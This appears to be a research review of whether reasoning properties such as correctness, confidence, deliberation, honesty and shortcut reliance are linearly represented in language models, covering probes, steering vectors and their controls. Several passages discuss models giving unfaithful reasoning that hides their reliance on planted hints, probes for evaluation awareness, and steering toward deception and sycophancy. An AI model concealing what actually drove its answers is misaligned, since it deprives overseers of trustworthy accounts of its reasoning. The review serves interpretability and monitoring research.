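# Are abstract properties of reasoning quality linearly represented inside language models?

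## What it means to represent a property as a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a neural network stores concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations. If it holds for the difference between English and French, an observer can tell which language a text is in from how far a language model's internal state lies along one direction, and pushing the state along that direction turns English output into French. The idea goes back at least to 2013, when researchers found that the vectors a network assigns to words obey a rough arithmetic, in which "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". It has since become a working assumption of much research on the internals of language models. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

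Many of the features in those papers are properties of the text or of the world it describes, such as the text's sentiment or a city's latitude. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, there are also properties of the reasoning itself, such as whether the argument is on a correct path, whether the model is confident, whether it is actually deliberating, whether it is using a shortcut, and whether it is honest about what led to its answer. If these properties were also represented as directions, a monitor could read them while the model works, and an engineer could perhaps strengthen or weaken them. Testing this requires a precise definition of "represented as a direction", because researchers use the phrase for several claims, and one can be true when another is false.

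### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands long, called the token's activation. We can treat an activation as a point h in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a vector in that space.

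Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each layer computes f(h) from the activation h and adds it to h, so the next layer receives h + f(h). This running sum is called the residual stream. Its additive form is a good reason to look for directions, because an early layer can store information by adding a vector, and a later layer can retrieve it with a weighted sum of the entries of h.

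Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, formalize this idea as a theorem. Any feature that a model reads out through a linear map must occupy the same subspace in every context. They also trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic, replacing its linear output stage with a non-linear one. The model could reach about 95% accuracy, while a linear classifier on the same activations reached about 20%. So a network can hold information in a form that no linear method finds, if no later component has to read it linearly. The theorem covers only features that some component reads linearly, and it doesn't establish whether "this proof has gone wrong" is one of them.

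### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Suppose a researcher collects many traces, each the full chain of thought a model writes before its answer, and labels each trace by whether the answer is correct. A linear probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the activation h plus an offset b. Training picks the weights w and the offset so that correct traces score high and incorrect ones score low.

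The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, AUROC is not inflated when one class is much more common than the other, as often happens in work on reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took single activations from a chain of thought and copied each into a second run, in which the same model had to answer the same question immediately. They then tested whether a probe could predict which activations would make the second run answer correctly. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, only 17% of the activations did, so a probe that always answered no would be right 83% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5. Their trained probes had an average AUROC of 0.84 over 25 tasks.

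Subtracting the average activation of the cases that lack the property from the average of those that have it gives a direction without any training. This difference-in-means vector has as many entries as the probe's weights, but the two are not interchangeable, although people often treat them that way. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the difference vector is a displacement between activations, while the probe's weights define a way to measure activations. If one coordinate of the activations is rescaled so that its values double, the corresponding entry of the difference vector also doubles, but the probe's weight has to halve to give the same reading.

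Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, give an example in which the direction that represents a property differs from the direction a probe uses to read it. Suppose a model represents "cat" and "happy" along two directions that are not perpendicular. A probe for "cat" that ignores happiness must be perpendicular to the "happy" direction, so it cannot point along the "cat" direction. Such overlap is probably normal in language models. Garg and colleagues prove that a layer can store exponentially more features than it has dimensions, provided only a few are active at a time. They also prove that reading the features linearly requires more dimensions than unrestricted decoding does. The number needed grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, instead of in proportion to it.

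### Changing a property by steering and erasure

Steering means adding a multiple of a vector v to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the text may become incoherent. A property therefore counts as steerable only if the behaviour changes in the intended way without general damage to the output. For example, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a single language direction reliably switched the language a model wrote in, across model families and sizes, although the best layer for adding it varied between models.

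Erasure instead removes information. The simplest method scales v to a unit vector u and replaces each activation h with h − (u·h)u, which has no component along u. More thorough methods remove everything that a linear probe could use to read the property. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) reports that linear erasure removed most of the information about verbal number (whether a verb is singular or plural). However, a single direction seldom carries all the information about a property. When the researchers who studied the language axis removed their direction, the output language changed strongly in some settings, but the models' activations still distinguished languages. They concluded that the direction was a compact and useful part of a wider representation.

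### Strong, weak and causal versions

The strong form of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses is a direction. There are several counterexamples. The best known is the days of the week, which Lee and colleagues list as circular in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. On a circle, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in almost opposite directions, so no single vector means "one day later". Months form circles too. The same survey lists spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition and concentric rings for token position in an older type of network. These shapes may also depend on the layer. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, which describes activations as sums of straight and curved parts, that the circles for days appear only in middle layers. A circle lies in a plane, and Yao and colleagues count a feature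 that needs two dimensions as compatible with linearity in a wider sense, but a single vector cannot represent such a feature.

The weak form of the claim is that some features are directions. This is surely true, and it is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that is not a direction does not contradict it.

A third version has more content. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from pairs of words that differ in one concept only, such as "king" and "queen", and separate three things people mean by a linear representation of that concept:

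1. Subspace: the differences between the members of all such pairs lie along one shared direction.
2. Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept's value.
3. Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

They prove that the three fit together under a suitable inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles between vectors. The proof concerns the final layer, just before the model chooses its next word, where the scores of the candidate words are linear in the activation. Lee and colleagues stress that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in middle layers, and that the proof gives no guarantee there. A good probe in a middle layer may therefore not provide a working steering vector.

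They propose that researchers stop asking whether the hypothesis is true, because a claim becomes testable only once it specifies a model, a layer, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Changing any one of these may change the answer. For example, one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and under 30% in a larger one. One paper may define "gender" as the step from "king" to "queen" and another as a stereotype about nurses, so success with the first definition is not evidence about the second. A result about one model also does not automatically carry over to its successor. With all four items fixed, the claim is that there exist weights and an offset for which the average error over that dataset stays below a stated tolerance, which an experiment can refute.

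This may look like pedantry about definitions, but a change of definition once reversed a result outright.

### Black and white, mine and yours

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of legal moves in Othello, a two-player board game played with black and white discs. They then used probes to try to read the state of the board from its activations. Non-linear probes recovered the state of the squares with high accuracy and linear probes did badly, which suggested that the network stored the board in a non-linear form.

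In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares had reached 62% to 75% accuracy, depending on the layer, which is poor given that guessing the most likely state of each square at each point in the game gets 61.8%. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, reached 99% by the middle of the network. The color probes did worse because black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so a probe for black would have to flip the sign of its weights every turn, which a single weighted sum cannot do.

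They then steered the network by adding a "mine" or "yours" vector at each layer, which should make it predict the moves that would be legal if the disc had the other owner. They counted wrong or missing moves, judged against the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the average fell from 2.72 errors without the intervention to 0.10 with it. A more elaborate non-linear method had averaged 0.12. Vectors for "empty", which remove a disc from the board, reduced the average to 0.02.

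A failed linear probe may therefore only show that the researcher picked the wrong label. There are few candidate labels to try for a disc, but a great many for something like "sound reasoning", with no rulebook to suggest which of them the network might use.

### Four claims of rising strength

A statement that a model "represents" a property can amount to any of these:

1. Decodable on similar data. A probe reads the property in fresh cases from the same source as its training cases.
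2. Decodable on new data. The same probe, without retraining, reads it in other tasks, topics or wordings.
3. Used by the model. The model's later computation depends on this information, so that removing or replacing it changes what the model does.
4. Steerable. Adding a vector changes the behaviour in the intended direction and leaves the rest of the output in order.

A probe can score much lower on other tasks than on the one it was trained on. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes for Llama averaged 0.84 on new questions from their own task, but 0.65 on tasks that called for a different type of reasoning. That is still better than chance, as were the results for nearly all pairs of tasks, but only the second average is evidence of how general the direction is.

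Testing the third claim requires intervening on the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the internal features weighted by a probe's direction with those that drive the output of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, and found that the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that both the probe and the model used flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe used and 1% for random features. Much of the probe's accuracy therefore came from information that had little effect on the model's output.

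Use does not guarantee steerability either, because a steering vector applies the same displacement to every input, while the model may draw on the information differently from case to case. The order is also not strict, since a vector can steer the model even when the information cannot be read from the activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests this on 72 pairings of a model with a task, such as naming a country's capital. It reads the activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output stage to an earlier layer and lists the words it favours. In 10 pairings, a vector for the task steered the model although the logit lens could not read the answer. In only 3 could the answer be read although the vector did not steer. A trained probe might have found more answers, so the 10 cases are better evidence about the logit lens than about what the activations contain.

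### How a probe can be right for the wrong reason

A probe is trained to separate two sets of cases, and it can use any difference between them to do so. Park and colleagues give the example of a collection in which the French texts are mostly about men, where a probe for French will put some weight on maleness. In reasoning research the confounding difference is usually length, because models tend to write more on problems that are hard for them. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that length alone separated right from wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 across eight models. A probe for correctness that scores 0.85 on such data may therefore be detecting only how long the model has been writing. Length can also explain signals that look psychological. Counting words like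 "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for one model, but this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, once Althoubi removed the effect of length.

Several controls exist, and each catches something different.

Shuffled labels test whether a probe is powerful enough to memorise. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), where they trained the same kind of probe on randomly labelled inputs as a control. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus the control's score on the random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats low selectivity as a sign that the probe may be exploiting spurious features. High selectivity doesn't rule out a probe that reads only length, because shuffling also breaks the link between length and the labels. Shuffling labels only among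 examples with the same value of the suspected correlate solves this problem. Mehrafarin and Konstas knew that activations from early in a chain passed their test more often than late ones, so they shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. Their probes still beat the controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain the result.

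Researchers can also remove a correlate directly from the activations. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tests a probe for specious methodology in the sources a model reads, a task on which length alone scored 0.81. Projecting out the direction that tracks length lowered the probe's score on other domains from 0.92 to 0.79, which leaves a good deal that length does not explain. To control for wording, researchers can compare a probe with a classifier that sees only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses queries with deliberately misleading vocabulary to test probes for the capabilities a request calls for. The probes beat a simple classifier based on word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points.

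Testing on held-out domains is the most demanding of the common controls, and it can reveal correlates that nobody thought to list. Probes for "evaluation awareness", meaning whether a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use, can score near 100% by detecting the format of test questions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a design that prevents this by matching samples for length and putting test content in casual format and ordinary content in test format, so that format no longer predicts the label. Even a change of domain misses a correlate that also holds in the new domain. In all eight of Althoubi's models, length was a weaker signal on other benchmarks but did not disappear.

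Interventions are compared against random directions as a control. Any large enough change to a model's activations will disturb the model, so a steering vector has to have a larger effect than a random vector of the same length. Similarly, the 27% of outputs flipped in Gemma is meaningful only in comparison with the 1% flipped by random features.

### A direction that separates and does nothing

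Suppose a probe passes all of these tests. Steering along the direction can still fail, and an example with two numbers shows how.

Suppose each activation has two entries, x and y, which average (3, 1) for correct traces and (1, 0) for incorrect ones. The difference-in-means vector is then (2, 1). Used as a probe, this vector gives each trace a score of 2x + y, which is 7 for the average correct trace and 2 for the average incorrect one. If individual traces stay close to their group's average, a cut-off of 4.5 separates the groups without error.

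Suppose the later layers read only the combination x − 2y. This is 3 − 2 = 1 for the average correct trace and 1 − 0 = 1 for the average incorrect trace. Adding the difference vector to the average incorrect trace moves it to (3, 1), so the probe now classifies it as correct. But the vector contributes 2 − 2 = 0 to x − 2y, so steering with it has no effect on the later layers at any strength α, even though the property is perfectly decodable. Erasure has no effect on them either. Removing the (2, 1) direction moves both averages to (0.2, −0.4), so the probe can no longer distinguish them, but x − 2y is still 1.

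The opposite mistake is possible in the same example. The first entry alone also separates the groups, 3 against 1, so (1, 0) is a good probe. Steering with it changes x − 2y by α, and an experimenter might report that the model acts on the correctness of its reasoning. But the later layers receive the same value on average from correct and incorrect traces, so steering has changed something unrelated to the difference between them. The outcome can depend on which of two equally accurate vectors is used for steering, which is one reason Mehrafarin and Konstas built theirs from averages rather than probe weights.

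The pattern also occurs in real networks, though they have thousands of dimensions and non-linear layers, and it is harder to inspect what their later layers use than it is here. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. A linear probe on an early layer predicted how much of the task remained with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Changing the object named in the instruction hardly affected the prediction, so the probe had been relying on the images alone. When they retrained the probe at a later layer and included such swapped instructions, it responded to them properly, but its R² was only 0.33. To steer the model, they added enough of the early-layer probe's direction at that layer to register as a fifth of the task completed. Probes on later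 layers showed no change in progress, and the robot's actions did not move towards those of the later stage.

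## Properties of reasoning compared with concrete features

No single word or object marks how far a robot has got with its task, and the answer changes from moment to moment. Properties of reasoning are similar in both respects, which makes them harder to define and label than the language of a text. The following five need separate definitions because they often occur together:

1. Correct path: a trace is on a correct path at a given point if the model would probably reach the right answer by continuing from there. A stricter definition also requires every step so far to be valid.
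2. Confidence: the model's internal estimate of how likely its current answer, or its current approach, is to be right. Verbalized confidence, which the model states when asked, may differ from it.
3. Deliberation: the model is deliberating while its answer is still open, so that what it writes next can change the outcome.
4. Honesty: a statement is honest if it matches what the model internally represents as true. Reasoning is honest, or "faithful", if the trace describes what actually led to the answer.
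5. Shortcut reliance: the answer depends on something that replaces the intended work, such as a hint in the prompt or a memorized solution.

### Cases that separate the five

A model can misremember a formula, apply it carefully and state the wrong result with high confidence. Its reasoning goes wrong at the formula, but its trace still faithfully describes how it got the answer. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for faithfulness, the instructions for human annotators allow a faithful trace to contain factual or logical errors. Researchers need confident errors like this one to tell a probe for correctness from a probe for confidence, because both probes would have the same training labels if the model were confident exactly when it was right.

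Suppose the prompt contains a remark that the answer is B, and the model follows the remark and answers B, which is right. The response counts as a success under an answer key, even though the model relied on a shortcut. Its reasoning is honest if it states in the trace that it is following the remark, and dishonest if it presents a derivation that played no part in the choice.

*RFEval* (2026) creates further combinations by planting a flaw in a model's reasoning and observing how the model continues. The benchmark counts a response as faithful if it follows the flaw to a wrong answer, or if it points out the flaw and corrects it. A response is unfaithful if the model recovers without acknowledging the flaw, which is called a "silent correction".

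Deliberation differs from effort because a model can write a long trace without reconsidering anything. It may write three thousand words of routine algebra for a result that was never in doubt, while a much shorter trace compares two methods and drops one. The long trace may also be correct or incorrect, and honest or dishonest.

### Four senses of "abstract"

"Abstract" can mean at least four things when applied to properties of reasoning, as opposed to a concrete topic such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

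"Abstract" can mean that a property does not depend on particular words. Texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, the worked example in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), usually contain "bridge" or "San Francisco". *AXBENCH* is a benchmark of 500 concepts, and a classifier that only counted words detected them with an average AUROC of 0.914, not far below the 0.942 of the best method based on activations. Arguments that contain a mistake have no comparable vocabulary in common. Deliberation is an intermediate case, since "Wait" often accompanies it, but a model can write "Wait" and then carry on as before.

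A property of reasoning can change within a trace. An article about a bridge is about the bridge throughout, but a proof can go wrong in one line and recover ten lines later, so a single label for the whole proof is wrong for some of its tokens. Steering has a related problem, because the usual method adds the same vector at every token, including those where nothing needs to change.

An abstract property of reasoning can be relational, meaning that its label depends on what the model would have done otherwise. For example, whether a model relied on a hint depends on what it would have done without the hint. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, defines faithfulness in this way. Its test changes the factors that the chain of thought named as decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour on both prompts matches what its reasoning implies.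 Two word-for-word identical traces can therefore have different labels. A probe takes activations only from the run that took place, so it can detect reliance on the hint only if that reliance leaves some mark on those activations.

Finally, calling a property abstract can mean that it is evaluative, so labeling it requires a standard. Someone has to decide what counts as a valid step, or when recall is a shortcut. For example, recalling that 7 × 8 = 56 is legitimate, but recalling the answer to a test question is not. A probe may also be unable to detect whether a solution meets the standard, because if a problem is far beyond the model's ability, the activations may contain information only about the model's confidence and not about whether the solution is correct.

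Refusal, the behaviour of declining a harmful request, falls between concrete features and abstract properties of reasoning. It is more general than a concrete feature such as a bridge, because a model can refuse thousands of different requests. But it is still easy to recognise, because the model opens with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that", and a reader can label the response without running the model again. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal. This suggests that other general behaviours may also be linearly represented, but it is little evidence about properties that are harder to recognise in a response.

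| Property | Independent of particular words | Changes within a trace | Depends on what the model would have done | Applies a standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | no | rarely | no | no |
| Refusal | mostly no | rarely | no | no |
| Correct path | yes | yes | yes, on how it would continue | yes |
| Confidence | mostly | yes | only if resampling defines it | no |
| Deliberation | partly | yes | yes | no |
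| Honesty | yes | sometimes | for reasoning, not for statements | yes |
| Shortcut reliance | yes | sometimes | yes | yes |

### Where the labels come from

A probe learns whatever its labels mark, including their mistakes. Researchers get labels for reasoning in four main ways.

Outcome checks compare the final answer with a key. They are easy to run and objective, but the key can be wrong. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tests whether models admit to using hints, puts the error rate in the answer key for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, at about 6.7%, which would be roughly 20 of the 300 questions it used. More seriously, outcome checks cover only the end of the trace, so a lucky guess gets the same label as a proof, and the sound first half of a failed attempt gets the same label as the mistake that made it fail.

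Resampling gives a label for each point in a trace. The researcher cuts the trace there, lets the model continue many times, and records how often it reaches the right answer. Recording how often it reaches the same answer instead gives a measure of confidence. Counting how often a trace proposes the same answer again also indicates confidence and takes less compute. Resampling estimates are noisy, with a standard error of 11 percentage points for 20 continuations and a true success rate of 50%. Even at 20 continuations per point, labeling 50 points in each of 1,000 traces takes a million continuations. The success rate measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer rather than whether its steps are valid, so a strong model that usually catches its own mistakes will have a high success rate immediately after making one.

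Labels for motivated reasoning rely on comparing a model's answers to paired prompts that differ in one respect, such as the presence of a hint. If the answer changes to the hinted one, the researcher infers that the hint caused the change. However, some answers would have changed anyway, because models sample their words at random. The method also misses cases where the model used the hint but would have given the same answer without it. And if every positive case contains a hint and no negative case does, a probe can succeed by detecting the hint itself. Labeling honesty also requires judging whether the reasoning trace discloses the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* counts only explicit mentions of the hint, so its classifier may mark a model as unfaithful when the model acknowledges the hint in other words.

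Language-model judges are appealing because they can label almost anything, but that includes properties they cannot observe. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) used a judge to sort 5,640 reasoning chains from three models into a fixed taxonomy, instructing it to consider only the reasoning and not the summary that followed. A judge of this kind sees the text but not what caused the answer, so it can mistake a plausible false account for a faithful one. Human annotators have the same limitation. *FaithCoT-Bench* asks them whether a chain reflects the model's "internal reasoning process", but they see only the question, the chain and the answer.

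Checks on judges vary. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses OpenAI's o3 to score faithfulness and compares judges on 16 outputs, with a small manual check that found "fair alignment". Even careful labels can mislead if their description is wrong. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that the documentation of a human-labeled benchmark did not match its labels, an error the maintainers later corrected.

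The same paper addresses a statistical problem in testing probes on such labels. If a researcher trains a probe at every layer and reports only the best score, that score will be partly due to luck. The remedy is to shuffle the labels many times, find the best layer's score for each shuffle, and compare the real best score with those scores.

### Surface features are often harder to steer

In the largest test of whether abstract properties are harder to steer than concrete ones, surface features of the text were the hardest. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, built a dataset called ASTEER from 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three small models. The 50 low-level concepts concern form, such as emojis, capital letters or an exact number of bullet points. The 50 mid-level ones concern manner, such as a formal tone or a clarifying question. The 50 high-level ones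 are personas, topics and ways of framing a whole answer.

For each concept, Fan and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector and a vector of probe weights from 50 positive and 50 negative examples. They steered with the difference-in-means vector at 45 strengths and the probe weights at 18, producing about 1.4 million outputs. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano sorted the outputs into three groups: the concept is missing, the concept is present in a coherent answer, or the answer has broken down. On 600 outputs, its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They excluded prompt-concept pairs where the unsteered model already showed the concept. The table gives the percentage of steering attempts that succeeded.

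| Model | Vector | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | difference in means | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | probe weights | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | difference in means | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | probe weights | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | difference in means | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | probe weights | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

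The low-level concepts did worst in all six rows. The rates are low throughout, partly because they appear to pool every strength, including many that were too weak or too strong. The strength that worked also differed widely between concepts, so a vector that fails at one strength may succeed at another.

Some low-level concepts are hard for reasons unrelated to abstraction. "Exactly 3 bullet points" requires the model to write three bullet points and then stop, but a constant vector encourages bullet points just as strongly after the third as before it. Fan and colleagues deliberately kept such concepts, although they expected some to be impossible. Reasoning properties that change within a trace may be hard for the same reason, because an engineer would want the model to reconsider at the faulty step, not at every step.

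*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supports the ASTEER result with steering strengths tuned for each concept. Its benchmark specifies each goal at three levels. For a personality trait, these might be to express autonomy, to express it through self-directed choices, and to use the phrase "self-authored". On Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means steering for personality scored 3.10 out of 4 at each of the first two levels, close to prompting, and 0.05 at the third, no better than no steering. The score combines how well the output expresses the concept with its relevance and fluency.

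However, a vector trained directly for steering with a method called RePS scored 2.12 on the same exact-wording goals. Adding a vector could therefore produce the required words to some extent, and the difference-in-means vector scored near zero because of how it was built.

Another kind of intervention even reversed the order. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) studied models that send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. They forced tokens towards chosen experts instead of editing the activations. A format change affected the text the model wrote, but a topic change mostly did not. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters when the model treated a colon in computer code like the colon in a clock time. Steering towards money made money words 3.6 times as likely as under a random choice of experts, but the model wrote no more of them.

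One reason may be that writing one digit makes further digits likely. Steering only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%. The success of an intervention can thus depend on whether the text it produces sustains the change, regardless of how abstract the target is.

### What the high-level concepts leave out

This evidence doesn't settle the question for reasoning properties, because ASTEER's high-level concepts are abstract in only some of the four senses. ASTEER classifies "Response mentions music" as high-level, but it depends on particular words about as much as the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge does. A lawyer's persona depends less on vocabulary, but it stays constant through the response, and a reader can recognize it without knowing what the model would otherwise have written.

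The properties closest to reasoning are in the mid-level group, which includes a brief self-check, explicit disclaimers of uncertainty and frequent hedging. These are still features of the text. A model can be steered to write "I may be wrong" while its internal confidence stays the same, and it can write that it is checking its work without doing so.

Xu and colleagues also built a set of concepts for "reasoning patterns", and their published example has the same limitation. For the concept of deductive reasoning, the model is asked how it decides whether a move in a board game is allowed. The answer that counts as matching describes the model as analysing the exact premises and avoiding assumptions, while the other describes it as relying on intuition. A vector computed from such pairs may capture how a model describes deduction without changing the quality of its deductions.

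### Dispositions, knowledge and mathematical concepts

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compares steering with prompting on behaviours closer to honesty. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. Each steering vector was a difference in means from layer 15, and GPT-4.1 scored the outputs from 0 to 100. Personality traits scored 90.8 with steering and 87.9 with prompting, and misaligned behaviours scored 71.3 with steering and 69.4 with prompting. Steering did much worse than prompting on targets that require specific knowledge, scoring 51.4 against 89.1 for public figures such as Marie Curie and 67.1 against 88.7 for stock characters such as pirates. Results varied by format, as steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters.

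Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts a model's dispositions but cannot supply knowledge that the context has not already activated. If that is right, steering may work better for honesty and confidence, which resemble dispositions, than for correctness, which requires knowledge of the right step.

The ranking is not firm, however. When Bas and Novak searched over steering strengths, peak success was highest for stock characters and formats. Steering towards personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and faded earlier as strength increased. The distance between positive and negative examples did not predict steering success, with a correlation of −0.05 across the 50 behaviours.

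Steering also badly damaged the output. Average relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. Traits that score well despite such losses do not count as steerable. The losses also cast doubt on the finding that steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points over prompting, because a judge may well see hallucination in a response that strays from the question.

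Mathematical concepts allow a sharper test because their definitions are exact. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) compared them with emotions in two reasoning models derived from DeepSeek's R1. Word statistics separated texts about different mathematical concepts almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98), so these concepts are closely tied to vocabulary. They were still hard to steer. Adding the vector of a broader concept to a text about a narrower one raised the frequency of the broader concept's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words in the smaller model, and a judge did not find that the text was more about the broader concept.

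Gangloff attributes the weak effect to geometry. For each concept, he computed the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. The vectors for emotions pointed slightly towards this direction, while those for mathematical concepts were almost perpendicular to it. At typical angles, a mathematical vector would need 50 to 100 times the strength of the name-writing direction to promote the name equally, compared with 11 to 18 times for an emotion vector. The text becomes incoherent long before a mathematical vector reaches that strength. Emotion vectors were better at changing which words came next, even though emotions are less tied to particular words than mathematical concepts are.

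Gangloff also asked whether the models represent a relational property, namely which objects belong to which mathematical structures. The tests included near misses, in which an object belongs to a broader structure but not to the one named. On structures it had not been trained on, a linear probe separated true statements from near misses with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger. The ordinary concept vectors failed to distinguish members from non-members, scoring 0.44 to 0.67. A different difference-in-means vector, computed at the point where a yes-or-no question names the object, scored 0.82 to 0.89 on such questions.

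The models therefore represented the relation linearly, and the ordinary vectors missed it because of the texts and tokens used to compute them. But that relation is between two things named in the prompt, whereas reliance on a hint is a relation between the actual run and a hypothetical run without the hint. Finding a direction for the first kind of relation does not show that hint reliance has one too.

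### Concrete concepts also resist steering

Concrete concepts can also be hard to steer, even when they are easy to detect. In early 2025, Wu and colleagues' AxBench tested the 500 concepts in two Gemma models, with 144 training examples per concept. Difference-in-means vectors were the best detectors, with the AUROC of 0.942 mentioned above, but scored only 0.239 out of 2 for steering, compared with 0.894 for prompting. Linear probes detected the concepts almost as well, at 0.940, but scored only 0.098 for steering. Xu and colleagues found steering worst at exact wording, which may partly explain these low scores, because many of the concepts concern particular words and phrases.

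As a ranking of methods, the benchmark is now mainly of historical interest, but its concepts are still used, for example in *Steerable by Design* (2026), which builds steering into a model's pretraining. That paper also points out a weakness in the AxBench data, where the same language model writes the examples of a concept and later judges whether steered text shows it. Any odd reading of the concept would affect both the examples and the judgments, and the score would not reveal it.

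Later work has improved the steering results. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer became steerable after small changes to the tokens and layers that supply the vector. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on the same 500 concepts and finds that some newer methods beat prompting on AxBench's score. One of these, A-PSR, learns how strongly to steer at each token instead of adding a constant vector.

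The advantage disappeared once Yang and colleagues counted a wider range of side effects, including losses in mathematics, knowledge and safety. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without doing more damage. Plain difference-in-means steering remained weak. On Gemma-2-2B, it raised the concept score by 0.31 out of 2 but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26 on the same scale. Prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. When a difference-in-means vector fails to steer a reasoning property, the result should be compared with these modest results for concrete concepts, rather than with the few concepts, such as language, that steer well.

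## Whether the reasoning is on a correct path

"The reasoning is on a correct path" can mean that the latest step is valid, that the goal is still reachable from the current state, or that the final answer will be right. A number puzzle shows how these come apart. The player gets six numbers and a target, picks two of the numbers, and adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides them. The result, which must be a positive whole number, replaces the two, and the game ends when the target appears. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a small language model to solve such puzzles by writing out its search, a task they call ChainSearch. One of their examples has the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425:

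1. 6 × 75 = 450, which leaves 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450.
2. BACK, a token that restores an earlier state, here the six starting numbers.
3. 10 × 50 = 500, which leaves 3, 6, 10, 75 and 500.
4. 500 − 75 = 425, the target. The trace closes with the expression (10 × 50) − 75.

Suppose the model had written 500 + 75 = 575 at the end instead. The arithmetic is valid, but no way of combining 3, 6, 10 and 575 gives 425, so the model can't reach the target without undoing that step. If it does undo it, its final answer may still be right. The model can also fail from a state where the target is reachable, by choosing a bad step later.

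Nwadike and colleagues are wrong to present the 450 in the first step as a dead end of this kind, because 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. If their labels come from a complete search of the remaining moves, the error affects only the illustration. It still shows that reachability is hard to judge by eye, even with six numbers.

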